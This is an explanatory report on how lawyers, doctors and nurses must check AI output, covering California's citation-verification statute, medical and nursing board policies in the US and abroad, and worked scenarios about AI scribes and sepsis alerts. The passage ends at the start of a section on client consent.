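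Under the older part of section 128.7, lawyers certify a filing after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", so a judge has to decide how much checking was reasonable. The judge doesn't have to decide that for citations under the new sentence, because a filing breaks the rule if it contains a citation that nobody responsible for the filing has verified.

The consequences are milder than the wording suggests. If an opponent seeks sanctions under section 128.7 or the judge raises the matter, the lawyer can generally avoid a penalty under that section by withdrawing or correcting the paper within 21 days. Otherwise the judge may give the lawyer instructions, impose a penalty payable to the court or, if the opponent asked for sanctions, order payment of the opponent's legal costs. The penalty may be no larger than needed to deter violations. A law firm normally shares responsibility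 for its lawyers' violations, but the judge may not fine a represented client for breaking the citation rule.

Section 128.7 does not apply to discovery motions, which concern the exchange of evidence before trial, so lawyers who file them have only the new statute's duty to take "reasonable steps". The citation rule applies only to lawyers, whereas Florida's new signature rule also covers people who represent themselves.

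The Senate Appropriations Committee said the bill might lead to more court filings, such as motions for sanctions, and make proceedings longer. It did not estimate how many filings there would be, but put the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500.

### Arbitrators and the effective date

The bill also covers arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute choose a private decision-maker instead of going to court. An arbitrator may not delegate any part of a decision to generative AI and must tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record. Another part of the bill provides for complaints against arbitrators and mediators who hold a voluntary State Bar certification.

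The American Arbitration Association, which launched an "AI arbitrator" for some construction disputes in 2025, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The association warned that badly calibrated safeguards could impede innovation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026).

Under California's default rule, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to GovBuddy, most bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, unless they have an urgency clause or set their own date. The Senate's analysis marks this bill as non-urgent, and the final text records a simple majority vote, whereas an urgent bill would need two-thirds.

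### How much checking each text requires

Two examples show the difference between the standards. In the first, a lawyer relies on AI summaries of 1,000 contracts after checking a random sample of 20. In the second, a lawyer files a brief with 20 citations after checking five, and all 20 turn out to be correct.

| Text | Key words | Is checking 20 of 1,000 summaries enough? | Is checking 5 of 20 citations enough? |
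|---|---|---|---|
| March comment on competence | "any output" | No | No |
| June comments on competence and candour | "all aspects"; verify cited authorities | Possibly, if little is at stake | No |
| Section 6068.1 | "reasonable steps" | Possibly, if little is at stake | Probably not |
| Section 128.7 | "personally verified" | The rule does not apply | No |

California is therefore strict about citations, but its statute gives lawyers about as much discretion over other AI work as the American Bar Association does. Only the March draft would have required lawyers to verify everything they used, and the committee has replaced that draft.

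The legislature loosened the citation rule shortly before passing it. The bill Morris described on 6 August 2026 still required lawyers to read the authorities they cited. The version that reached the governor at the end of the month omitted the words "read and", as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show. The same revision changed "the attorney" to "an attorney", so when several lawyers are responsible for a filing, apparently any one of them can verify a citation. In July, legislators had instead agreed that the filing lawyer would certify that they or a lawyer they supervised had read every cited case.

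A careless lawyer could now argue that confirming a case's name and date in a database is enough to verify it. This would defeat much of the rule's purpose. In *Noland*, 21 of the 23 quotations in one brief were fabricated, and a lawyer can't detect a fabricated quotation attributed to a real case without opening the case. Courts will probably still expect lawyers to read at least the passage they rely on, but the original wording would have settled the matter.

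### Was the statute necessary?

Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called the bill largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* replies that those rules vary by court and bar association and are harder to enforce than a statute.

Stacy is mostly right about verification, which competent lawyers already owed their clients and the courts. But the law does add a duty to disclose AI use for every court document, and it restricts what information lawyers can enter into AI tools, even with the client's consent. The citation rule also gives judges a simpler question to decide. The case for the statute would be stronger if the statute specified what lawyers must disclose and what counts as delegation.

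### Objections to the draft comments

Morris supports the State Bar's approach overall but finds the phrase "all aspects" too broad. Read literally, the phrase could require lawyers to examine computations they cannot inspect. He would limit the duty to "material aspects" and make the amount of checking depend on the tool's autonomy, the reliability of its sources and the consequences of an error.

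This objection was stronger against the March draft, which required lawyers to verify everything they used. Exercising judgment over all aspects of a tool can include deciding that some of them don't matter. Still, lawyers should not have to guess whether a disciplinary panel will read the comment that way, and Morris's wording would remove the doubt.

Another complaint is that the draft comments never mention AI agents. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, argues that an agent may make many decisions before it delivers a document. A lawyer who checks only the document could miss earlier mistakes, but retracing every step would mean redoing the work. Stephens, who works for a company that sells services to lawyers, fears that strict verification would make agents uneconomic.

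The article appeared in July but criticizes the March wording. It also interprets that wording inconsistently, first accepting that "output" most naturally refers to the final product and then concluding that lawyers would apparently have to audit every step.

The drafters cover agents in the 2026 guidance, which calls for more oversight by the lawyer when the system has more autonomy. Mohebbi and Brewer say that guidance and comments should be enough until AI creates problems that existing rules do not adequately address, and they accept that the rules themselves may then have to change. In LawNext's view, the proposed duties to verify and supervise would also apply to an agent that researches and drafts a brief. They do seem to apply, but Stephens is right that the comments give lawyers little idea of how to fulfil them.

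The candour comment has a more serious flaw. It would require lawyers to verify authorities before submitting them to a court, including "ensuring" that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". Morris objects that this implies a guarantee of perfect accuracy. A lawyer might read every case carefully and still misunderstand one, and opposing lawyers routinely accuse each other of taking decisions out of context. Midpage's *Comments on California's proposed AI rule* also singles out the candour proposal. The company, which sells an AI research tool, expects California's choice to influence other courts and regulators.

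The State Bar describes the comment as a clarification, and the committee did not change it in June. The existing rule forbids *knowingly* misquoting authorities. Since a comment cannot add a duty, an honest mistake should not become a breach. But a lawyer accused of misleading a court should not have to rely on that argument. Morris proposes requiring "reasonable steps to ensure" accuracy instead. Under that wording, it would still be a breach to file citations without checking them, and the standard would match the one the legislature chose for AI output in section 6068.1.

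## What must a doctor do before acting on an AI's output?

Under the national policy for American medical boards, doctors must apply their own judgment to anything an AI produces and be able to explain what they did with it. The policy, FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), is advisory, like the American Bar Association's opinion. It concerns most of the profession, since 81% of physicians in a national survey reported using AI, more than double the 2023 rate, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026).

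### The federation's policy

The federation's ethics committee started from the fact that medical boards can regulate doctors but not their tools. It expected rules on particular AI applications to fall behind the technology, so it relied on four established principles of medical ethics: respecting patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly. Its recommendations cover seven areas: transparency, education, responsible use, equity, privacy, oversight, and continual review of the law. Most of the recommendations give tasks to boards, hospitals, software developers or the federation itself. The doctor's own duties when making a decision are mainly in the policy's section on accountability.

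The committee wrote that doctors should answer for "any harms that occur" when they use AI. Taken alone, this would make a doctor answerable even for a hidden software fault that no careful colleague could have caught. But the committee then added that how far a board holds the doctor accountable should depend on the tool and its risks, and that scrutiny should rise as the tool's work comes closer to practising medicine. A program that recommends chemotherapy would presumably face far more scrutiny than one that books appointments.

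The committee regards AI as decision support, meaning that it assists a doctor's reasoning but doesn't replace it. Its strictest statement is that "failure to apply human judgement to any output of AI is a violation" of professional duty. This standard is less demanding than the one in California's March draft for lawyers, because a doctor can apply judgment without verifying the output, for example by deciding that an appointment reminder needs no checking.

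Doctors must also be able to explain a diagnosis and the treatment options independently, rather than just read out an AI's list of risks, before a patient can give informed consent. Informed consent is agreement given after hearing the risks, benefits and alternatives.

### Accepting and rejecting a recommendation

If a program recommends a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat, a doctor who follows the recommendation should be prepared to give a rationale, such as the patient's risk of stroke. Following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". California's rule on unverified citations is similar.

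A doctor who decides against the blood thinner should record the reason, such as a recent stomach bleed, and be ready to defend the decision if the patient then has a stroke. The doctor cannot ignore the tool's result, whether or not they follow it, and the record must show how they used it or will use it.

The committee tells doctors to write down why when they disagree with the AI, but only to have a reason ready when they agree. Agreeing therefore takes slightly less work than disagreeing. It should take more if the concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence is reason to reject it.

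The committee also wrote that the reason for disagreeing should generally be that the AI's recommendation would not meet the standard of care. But there are often two acceptable treatments, and a patient may prefer the one that the software ranked second. The doctor then has a good reason to depart from the recommendation, even though following it would also have been acceptable. The word "generally" allows for this, but the wording still makes the AI's choice the default, which seems inconsistent with the idea that AI only supports the decision. Requiring the same short note whether the doctor follows or rejects the recommendation would be fairer and probably safer.

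Some algorithms are too complex for anyone to trace how they reached a recommendation. The committee did not want boards to ban these "black box" tools, because patients may benefit from them. It expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output, and to explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care.

The second of these demands is fair, because a doctor can meet it using the patient's condition and the medical literature. But if no one can trace how an algorithm reached its output, a doctor's interpretation of the algorithm is a guess, and a confident guess could make a bad recommendation look better founded than it is. The Washington State Medical Association raised a related objection when the state's medical commission proposed an AI policy. It was concerned that the proposal expected physicians to understand information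 about algorithms that might be proprietary (WSMA, 2024). The commission was still drafting a policy in August 2026.

### What individual states have added

The Oregon Medical Board's *Artificial/Augmented Intelligence* (2024), issued the same month as the federation's policy, requires doctors to be able to assess the quality of AI outputs and guard against complacency, "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice". A doctor therefore cannot use the hospital's choice of software as an excuse. The board also expects AI to raise the standard of care and recommends that doctors become fluent in the relevant tools to keep up. The federation likewise warned that doctors who underrate AI may miss ways to help their patients. Neither body requires doctors to use AI, but a doctor who refuses all of it may eventually have to justify that decision too.

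The New Mexico Medical Board's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024, revised August 2025) makes doctors and physician assistants responsible for any care decision that AI influences. Violations may lead to a reprimand, a fine, compulsory retraining, or the suspension or loss of a licence. The board's power to punish comes from the state's Medical Practice Act, which requires doctors to practise with reasonable skill and safety. The board considers that failing to understand or oversee AI properly could count as unprofessional conduct.

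New Mexico asks doctors only to have a "basic understanding" of AI and to be aware of its limitations and biases, whereas the federation wants them to know about a tool's design and training data. New Mexico also restricts which tools doctors may use. A tool should have clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, do no more than support a practitioner's decision, or come with a clear account of its intended use, limits, training data and known biases. Since meeting one of these conditions is enough, a great many products would qualify.

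The Texas Legislature went further and passed a statute, *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025. It allows a health care practitioner to use AI "for diagnostic purposes", including treatment recommendations, on three conditions. The practitioner must be acting within the scope of their licence, no other law may forbid the use, and the practitioner must review all records created with AI in a way that meets the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The practitioner must also tell patients about the use of AI.

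Earlier versions of the bill stated the duty to review more clearly. The version first put before the Texas Legislature required practitioners who used AI for "diagnostic or other purposes" to check that the information was accurate for that patient before entering it in the record. A later version covered only diagnostic uses but still required a review to ensure that the data was "accurate and properly managed", which is almost the federation's wording. The final text replaced that phrase with the reference to the board's standards.

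Those standards contain no instructions for reviewing an AI's work. The Texas Medical Board's *Medical Records* rule, as it stood in March 2025, requires a "complete, contemporaneous, and legible" account of each patient encounter and lists what the account must contain. The closest it comes to addressing AI output is requiring that any pre-populated fields contain current and accurate information. The board had shortened its records rules two months earlier, according to *Revised TMB rules now in effect*, from the liability insurer TMLT. A year after the statute took effect, the changes in the board's *Rule Changes Effective September 3, 2026* (2026) included new training requirements on nutrition and forensic evidence but nothing on AI or medical records.

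A Texas doctor has a statutory duty to review but very little guidance on how to do it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each deliberate one. A licensing agency can suspend or revoke a licence under the statute only after three violations, but a single false record may well break the older records rule.

Texas has a stricter rule for behaviour analysts, who design programmes to change behaviour, than for doctors. Behaviour analysts must personally verify that AI-derived treatment material is accurate and based on evidence, and document the verification in the client's file. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists the rule. It also reports that by the middle of 2026, six states had passed seven laws that year on AI in clinical care, most of them about mental health. In Colorado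 and Maine, for example, a therapist may not let AI generate a treatment plan without reviewing it.

California's newest requirement applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. From 1 January 2027, they must take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians retain "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care. The law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), also bars these workplaces from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law.

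An earlier version would have made these institutions ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI's output. The California Hospital Association reasonably objected that this would make a hospital legally responsible for something "only the individual practitioner can actually do or fail to do". Legislators dropped the requirement, according to the summaries of successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). As a result, the law protects a doctor's ability to exercise judgment but doesn't require the doctor to do so.

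The governor vetoed a companion bill on 30 September 2026, the day he signed this one. The California Hospital Association opposed the companion bill. According to its *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, the bill would have let workers who provide direct patient care override an AI's output and barred hospitals from punishing them for doing so, even if a patient came to harm. Doctors are less free to disagree with the software if their employer can punish them for it.

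### Regulators abroad

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC), which registers the country's doctors, divides responsibility more explicitly than the federation does. Under its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, while those who created, tested or updated the technology, including developers and employers, remain responsible for that work. But the GMC regulates neither software companies nor hospitals, so in practice it can enforce these responsibilities only against its registrants.

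The council's general standards also require doctors to report incidents in which software puts or could put a patient at risk. Most of the American texts don't go this far. Reporting an AI's mistake, as well as correcting it, may protect other patients whose doctors use the same product.

Australia's regulator, Ahpra, applies the existing codes of conduct for health practitioners to AI in *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*. Practitioners "must apply human judgment to any output of AI", even if the tool is officially approved as a medical device. The user or organization should test the tool before clinical use. At a minimum, practitioners should read the product information on how the tool was trained, which populations it was tested on, what it is for and where not to use it. This is a better standard than the federation's because a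 working doctor can meet it without guessing at an algorithm's reasoning.

Other regulators have also preferred guidance to binding standards. British Columbia's medical college issued interim principles instead of a practice standard on AI, which it considered "not feasible" because the technology keeps changing (CPSBC, *New Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine interim guidance posted*, 2024). The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) also covers systems that act autonomously in ways that can influence clinical decisions. FSMB (2026) has set up a workgroup on such systems.

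### A symptom the patient never reported

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to sign. Suppose a patient sees a doctor about a cough. The scribe's draft is accurate except that it includes chest pain when climbing stairs, which the patient never mentioned. The doctor signs the note without reading it.

| Text | Does it cover the note? | Did the doctor breach it? |
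|---|---|---|
| FSMB policy | Yes, through a duty to review AI-made records for accuracy | Yes, but the policy only advises boards |
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Only if the doctor also uses AI for diagnosis | If so, yes |
| Texas records rule | Yes, like any other record | Probably, since the note misreports the visit |
| New Mexico policy | Not by name, but doctors must oversee their use of AI | Probably |
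| Oregon statement | Not by name, but doctors must assess AI outputs | Probably |
| California Assembly Bill 1979 | Probably not | Probably not |
| GMC standards | Yes, through the duty to keep accurate records | Yes |
| Ahpra guidance | Yes, by name | Yes |

Texas's AI statute might not apply to AI scribes, one of the most common AI products in medicine, because merely writing up a conversation is arguably not a diagnostic use. But if the same doctor also uses AI to suggest diagnoses, the duty covers "all records created with artificial intelligence", which should include the scribe's note. The original bill, which included the words "or other purposes", would have avoided this inconsistency.

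California's law exempts documentation that "does not involve the application of professional judgment". An AI scribe that only writes down what a patient reported is probably exempt, but one that also proposes a diagnosis probably is not, because the law's definition of clinical decision support includes recommendations on diagnosis.

In Ahpra's *Case studies*, an AI scribe adds a diagnosis to a patient's record. The practitioner remains responsible for the record, including any errors the software makes, and must decide whether to accept the diagnosis. The GMC's guidance on AI does not discuss scribes, but its general standards tell doctors to keep accurate formal records of their work. Medical Protection, an organization that defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, applies that duty to transcription software.

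American boards also discipline doctors for failing to keep adequate records. This was the basis for 6% of all their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, according to the federation.

Now suppose the doctor did read the note but missed the line. Ahpra makes practitioners responsible for checking, which this doctor did. The federation wants doctors to review AI-made records "to ensure that the data captured is accurate". Taken literally, no doctor can always do that, because even honest readers miss things. California's proposed comment on lawyers' candour raises the same difficulty. A board would probably be more lenient with a doctor who read the note carefully and missed an error than with one who never read it, but it may struggle to tell which happened, because both doctors signed the note. McDonald (2026), an adviser at the Australian indemnity insurer, warns in *Lost in ‘transcription’*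 that notes count as reviewed and approved once they enter the patient's record. A doctor who signs a note without reading it therefore creates false evidence that they reviewed it.

### Why medicine has no citation check

A doctor who opens an AI's draft note in the evening, after seeing twenty other patients, may have only memory to check it against, because the patient described the cough aloud in the consulting room. A legal citation is easier to check because it refers to a public document that will still be available in ten years.

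Healthed's *Four in 10 doctors use AI scribes, and some advocates are worried* compares checking AI notes to the fact-checking that lawyers now have to do because of invented citations. Doctors have the harder job, because they may have to phone the patient to confirm a symptom, while a lawyer can look up the case.

A recording would help a doctor check the note, if the software keeps one and the doctor has time to replay it. Replaying a fifteen-minute consultation takes about fifteen minutes, which may be more time than the scribe saved. A transcript is quicker to search but may come from the same software and contain the same speech-recognition errors. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) distinguishes ambient scribes from verbatim transcription, so a doctor cannot check the note against the conversation word for word.

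The easiest reliable way to check the note is with the patient, before they leave. A doctor who reads the history back aloud would probably hear at once that there was no chest pain, and might also learn of a symptom that the scribe left out. Ahpra lists missing information among the known scribe errors, and a doctor who only reads the note will not notice an omission unless they remember what is missing. In *Why AI scribes still need human oversight*, the HPCA, which supports health professional councils in New South Wales, advises clinicians to adjust their workflow to allow time for checking. None of the regulators' texts in the table specifies when the check must happen, but a note is much easier to check within minutes of the consultation than hours later.

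If the invented symptom stays in the record, the next doctor is even less likely to notice the error. That doctor might put the record through a decision-support tool, which recommends heart tests because of the chest pain. The recommendation makes sense given the record, so the doctor can give a sound rationale for following it, as the federation requires. The patient would still undergo tests for a symptom they never had, because having to give a rationale exposes bad reasoning but not false facts in the record.

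A doctor can check some AI outputs against a source, such as by looking up a drug dose in a reference work, comparing a laboratory value with the original report, or reading the guideline that a chatbot cites. Predictions and diagnoses are the hardest to check, because the correct answer may not be available yet when the doctor has to act. For example, a doctor may have to decide what to do about a shadow on a scan a week before a biopsy shows whether it is cancer.

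Even a patient's outcome may not show whether a risk score was accurate. Suppose a tool gives a patient a 10% chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the patient stays well. The chance of that outcome was 90% if the score was right and 98% if the true risk was only 2%, so the doctor learns almost nothing from one such patient about whether the tool works. A hospital could see the difference among 200 patients with the same score, because about 20 should develop sepsis if the tool is accurate and about 4 if the true risk is 2%.

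An individual doctor rarely has those 200 patients or the time to follow them up, so the federation also recommended that hospitals, insurers and others who select AI tools give doctors performance reports and review the tools regularly. Medical boards can discipline the doctor who followed the score, but they cannot make a hospital follow this recommendation.

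## What is expected of nurses?

Nurses, like doctors, must use their own judgment whatever the software recommends, and they answer to a licensing board for the result. But nurses seldom choose the software. Those in hospitals get whatever the hospital has installed, whereas a doctor with a private practice can decide not to buy an AI scribe. *A.B. 2575* (2026), a union fact sheet from the California Nurses Association, lists patient records, staffing systems and clinical decision support among the places where hospitals are adding AI.

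Much of the AI output also arrives without anyone on the ward asking for it. For example, a warning that a patient may be developing sepsis appears on the screen, or a staffing score determines how many nurses work a shift. *Regulating at the AI frontier*, by Galatzan, Johnson and colleagues, points out that nurses may not even realize AI is involved. They could still have to answer for outcomes it influenced, including when they had no authority to override it.

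### The professional bodies' positions

*The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Stokes, 2022) sets out the American Nurses Association (ANA)'s current position on AI, adopted in 2022. The position relies on the ANA's code of ethics, which treats technology as an aid to a nurse's knowledge and skill. Under the code, nurses are accountable for their practice "even in instances of system or technology failure".

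The position also makes nurses who bring AI into their practice responsible for ensuring that it is valid, using it appropriately and continuing to check its reliability. This is a lot to ask of a nurse who did not choose the tool. In a passage on privacy, the association concedes that many record systems rely on trade secrets, which makes it "unrealistic" to expect transparency. The same secrecy makes it hard for a nurse to judge a tool's accuracy, and a hospital is better placed to test the tool by its results.

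In April 2026 the American Nurses Association (ANA) brought together nursing leaders from practice, research, regulation and industry, and it published their consensus report on 5 May. The report lists overreliance on AI, unclear liability, biased algorithms and extra mental work from badly introduced tools among the risks (American Nurses Association, 2026). It also notes a lack of standards written for nursing. Many participants feared for their licences, according to Meadowlands Media's *ANA Calls for Nurse-Led Guardrails on AI in Healthcare*.

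The 2026 group was less willing than the association had been in 2022 to accept secrecy about how AI systems work. *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the group considered opaque "black box" systems incompatible with professional accountability and wanted nurses to be the final authority in all care decisions. Taken literally, the last point goes too far, since most nurses cannot prescribe drugs or overrule a doctor. The group presumably meant that software should never override a nurse's decision on matters within the nurse's licence.

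The American Academy of Nursing is an honorary society for leaders in the field. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, approved in February 2026, warns that nurses may suffer moral distress when an AI recommendation conflicts with their judgment. It calls for "transparent escalation pathways", so that a nurse who disagrees knows whom to call. It also says hospitals should study how a tool will change nurses' work before they start using it, because alerts and documentation software can create work that nobody counts.

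### Few of these texts bind nurses

None of these three documents binds nurses, and American rules on how nurses must handle AI output seem very rare. In *Advancing nursing regulation in the digital era* (2025), Zhong, Spector and colleagues found that guidelines specific to nursing "remain scarce in the United States". Four of the five authors worked for the National Council of State Boards of Nursing and the fifth was its president-elect, so they were well placed to know. They proposed adding AI to the council's model act, a template for state law, and having boards write accountability for AI use into their licensing policies.

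Boards can still discipline nurses under their general rules. But Galatzan and colleagues note that many states' nurse practice acts do not address decisions that a nurse shares with software, so boards may struggle to judge such cases. They also reviewed state legislation up to March 2025 and found bills in five states to protect nurses' autonomy or scope of practice, none of which had become law. Minnesota's bill would have stopped hospitals from using technology that limits a bedside nurse's independent judgment.

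Canadian regulators have published more guidance. The provincial colleges of nursing license nurses, so their advice suggests how they are likely to judge a complaint. The College of Registered Nurses of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most detailed. It tells nurses to check AI output against clinical guidelines and their own assessment, and to keep up skills such as calculating doses so that they can tell when a tool is wrong.

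Some of the advice from Alberta's nursing college suits a clinic owner better than an employee. For example, the college advises nurses to use only tools with built-in features that explain their output, but a hospital nurse cannot remove tools that lack these features. The college recognizes that nurses sometimes cannot verify an output, and recommends that they then seek guarantees from the employer or vendor that the tool is reliable. This is sensible, although the college does not promise that such a guarantee would protect a nurse in a disciplinary case.

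The College of Nurses of Ontario's *Artificial intelligence in nursing practice* holds nurses responsible for their decisions about care and expects them to follow their employer's policies. Most of the page is questions for nurses to consider, such as whether they could do the task without AI. One is whether a nurse may use AI if the employer has no policy on it, and the college does not answer it. The College of Registered Nurses of Manitoba also has a resource, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Registered Nursing Practice* (2025).

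| Date | Text | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Position statement | American Nurses Association | None |
| 2025 | Law on nursing titles | Oregon legislature | Binding, but only on who or what may use the titles |
| 2025 | Practice advice | College of Registered Nurses of Alberta | Guidance from the licensing body |
| Undated | Web guidance | College of Nurses of Ontario | Guidance from the licensing body |
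| Feb 2026 | House Bill 4804, on nurses' use of AI | Illinois legislature | None: a bill, back in the Rules Committee in March |
| Feb 2026 | Position statement | American Academy of Nursing | None |
| May 2026 | Consensus report | American Nurses Association | None |
| Sep 2026 | Assembly Bill 1979, on clinical AI | California legislature | Binds hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from 1 Jan 2027 |
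| Sep 2026 | Assembly Bill 2575, on overriding AI | California legislature | None: the governor vetoed it |

Of the two binding American texts in the table, Oregon's law bars an AI agent from calling itself a nurse, and California's places duties on the workplace. Neither specifies what a nurse should do with an alert.

### A nurse who disagrees with an alert

Suppose a nurse is looking after a man with heart failure two days after an operation, and the hospital's software warns that he probably has sepsis. Hospital policy requires her to take blood for testing and start a large dose of intravenous fluid within the hour, under an order doctors signed in advance for all such alerts. She examines him. His heart rate rose when he walked to the bathroom but has since settled, and he has no fever. She thinks the alert is wrong, and she worries that the fluid could overload his heart.

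Nurses are expected to reach their own conclusions about the patient, according to every nursing text in the table that addresses the point. Alberta's college tells nurses to check an AI recommendation for accuracy, bias and whether it applies to the patient.

It is less clear whether she may depart from the hospital's policy, because Ontario's college expects nurses to follow both their professional standards and their employer's policies, and its AI guidance does not explain what to do when the two conflict. Her safest course is probably to take the blood, which carries little risk and might prove her wrong, and to hold the fluid while she calls the doctor, who can cancel the order. If the doctor insists on the fluid and she still thinks it dangerous, she needs someone senior to call. The academy's escalation pathways matter because without one she has to work out what to do on her own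 before the hour runs out.

The nurse cannot override some other parts of the system. She cannot make the alert less sensitive or turn it off for the ward. If she has too many patients because of a staffing score, she cannot add a colleague to the shift to give her time to examine this man properly.

Alberta's nursing college gives an example of what a nurse should record. Software suggests that a patient has a urinary tract infection. The nurse notes the suggestion, checks it against the patient's condition, history and clinical guidelines, and consults a nurse practitioner about antibiotics. The college would have her record this even though she agreed with the software, whereas the US Federation of State Medical Boards asks doctors for a written reason only when they disagree with it.

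The college mentions charting overrides only for robots and gives no example of a nurse rejecting a software recommendation, but the same format would work for one. The nurse in this case would record the time of the alert, what she found when she examined the patient, why she held the fluid, whom she called and what they decided. Galatzan and colleagues expect that boards may look for this kind of evidence that a nurse used judgment and challenged a flawed recommendation.

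However, if each note takes two minutes, notes on 20 alerts would take 40 minutes of a shift. A hospital that wants nurses to think about alerts has to allow time for the notes, or limit full notes to alerts that call for treatment.

### Who protects her

The nurse faces two separate risks because her employer controls her job and the board controls her licence. One of the Texas Board of Nursing's *Position Statements* distinguishes employment issues from licensing issues when someone accuses a nurse of abandoning a patient. By the same logic, following hospital policy might not protect her licence, and she could be fired for breaking the policy without losing her licence. If she withholds the fluid and the man does have sepsis, the hospital can point to its policy. If she gives it and he develops fluid on the lungs, the board can ask why she didn't question the order.

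California came close to giving nurses an explicit right to override AI. The California Nurses Association co-sponsored Assembly Bill 2575, the companion bill that the governor vetoed, which would have required employers to notify workers of that right. According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), an override would have had to be appropriate for the patient in the worker's judgment and within the worker's scope of practice. A California State Assembly committee analysis of another version describes protection for workers whether they followed the technology or overrode it, which would have helped this nurse, who could be blamed for either choice.

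The California Hospital Association objects to protecting workers even after a harmful override, which is a serious concern because a careless override can kill someone. But Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine* describes the bill as banning retaliation based "solely" on the override. On that reading, a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who dismissed the alert without examining the patient.

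Assembly Bill 1979, which the governor signed, requires hospitals to protect clinicians' independent judgment. A nurse could cite this new duty against a policy of punishing every override, since the two would be hard to reconcile. The duty is still weaker than a direct ban on retaliation.

### Responsibility without control

Many nurses consider this arrangement unfair. It seems wrong to hold people responsible for something they could neither understand nor change. A hospital nurse typically did not choose the tool, cannot inspect it and may never have been taught how it works. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 300 nursing schools in which 17% of programmes offered coursework in generative AI and 5% taught big data concepts.

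The usual reply is that patients need someone at the bedside whose duty is to notice when something goes wrong. Nurses have long been accountable for how they use equipment the hospital bought, such as IV pumps. The ANA's code makes them accountable for their own practice, but that doesn't mean they are at fault for every breakdown.

That reply works better for a pump than for a risk score, because a nurse can compare the pump's rate with the prescription but can compare a sepsis score only with her own assessment. The hospital bought the software partly to catch cases that her assessment would miss, so finding no fever doesn't prove the alert wrong, and a careful nurse who overrides alerts will sometimes be mistaken. A fair board would judge how well she assessed the patient and whether she called for help, even if the patient turned out to have sepsis.

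Nursing bodies have proposed several ways to share responsibility. The ANA's 2022 position calls for regulation that holds developers "morally accountable", which on its own would impose no penalty on them. Zhong and colleagues go further, calling for clear liability rules that define the responsibilities of "nurse and AI system". But software cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so the rules would need to name the developer and the hospital. Otherwise, writing AI accountability into licensing policies would only add to the nurse's burden.

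Galatzan and colleagues want boards to use records of how the model performed to distinguish a nurse's misjudgment from a failure of the system. This would help the nurse in the example if the board could get those records from the hospital or vendor, since she is unlikely to have them herself.

California law already bars those who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves in a lawsuit by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously, according to CalMatters. The vetoed bill would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a worker's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the legal link between their conduct and the injury. Without the bill, a California hospital can still try to blame a nurse who followed the AI, which the union National Nurses United called scapegoating.

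Both the ANA and the academy also want nurses to help choose the tools. The academy would include nurse scientists and health data specialists in purchasing decisions, governance committees and later monitoring. These specialists might well reject a bad product or insist on a better alert threshold, but the nurses who use a system on their shifts would still have no say over it once a committee had approved it.

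The stalled Illinois bill would help her more. According to BillTrack50, it would give nurses access to the data and main factors behind any recommendation used in direct care. If the nurse could see that the sepsis alert depended mostly on a heart rate taken just after the patient's walk, she would have a much better reason to reject it. The bill would prohibit staffing, triage and discharge decisions that rely solely on AI, and let the state investigate employers for violations. It would also put duties on the employer, which chose the tool and can change it. FastDemocracy's *Registered Nurse Use of AI* (2026) records no vote on the bill.

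## What client and patient information may be given to an AI?

Professionals usually have to tell an AI something about a client or patient to get a useful answer, and checking the answer doesn't protect the information they entered. As a rough guide, American lawyers and doctors may enter identifiable information into a tool if its vendor has agreed by contract to keep it confidential, but should keep it out of ordinary consumer chatbots. Lawyers are bound mainly by an ethical duty of confidentiality, which a client can often waive, while most doctors must also obey a federal privacy law.

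### How a confidence can leak

Some vendors use what their customers type to train later versions of a model. Training adjusts the model to predict that text, without storing a copy of each document. Most of what people type never reappears word for word, but a distinctive passage sometimes does. For example, a lawyer might ask a chatbot to polish a letter about a client's secret plan to buy a competitor. Months later, a stranger could ask the same chatbot about the competitor and get an answer that mentions a likely buyer.

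Formal Opinion 512, from the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls products of this kind "self-learning" tools and raises concerns about them even when only one firm uses them. An answer given to a lawyer working for one client could contain another client's confidential information, and the lawyer could put it in a court filing without recognizing that it is confidential. The answer might also reach a lawyer behind an ethical wall, which a firm sets up to keep lawyers with a conflict of interest away from a matter.

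### When the client has to agree

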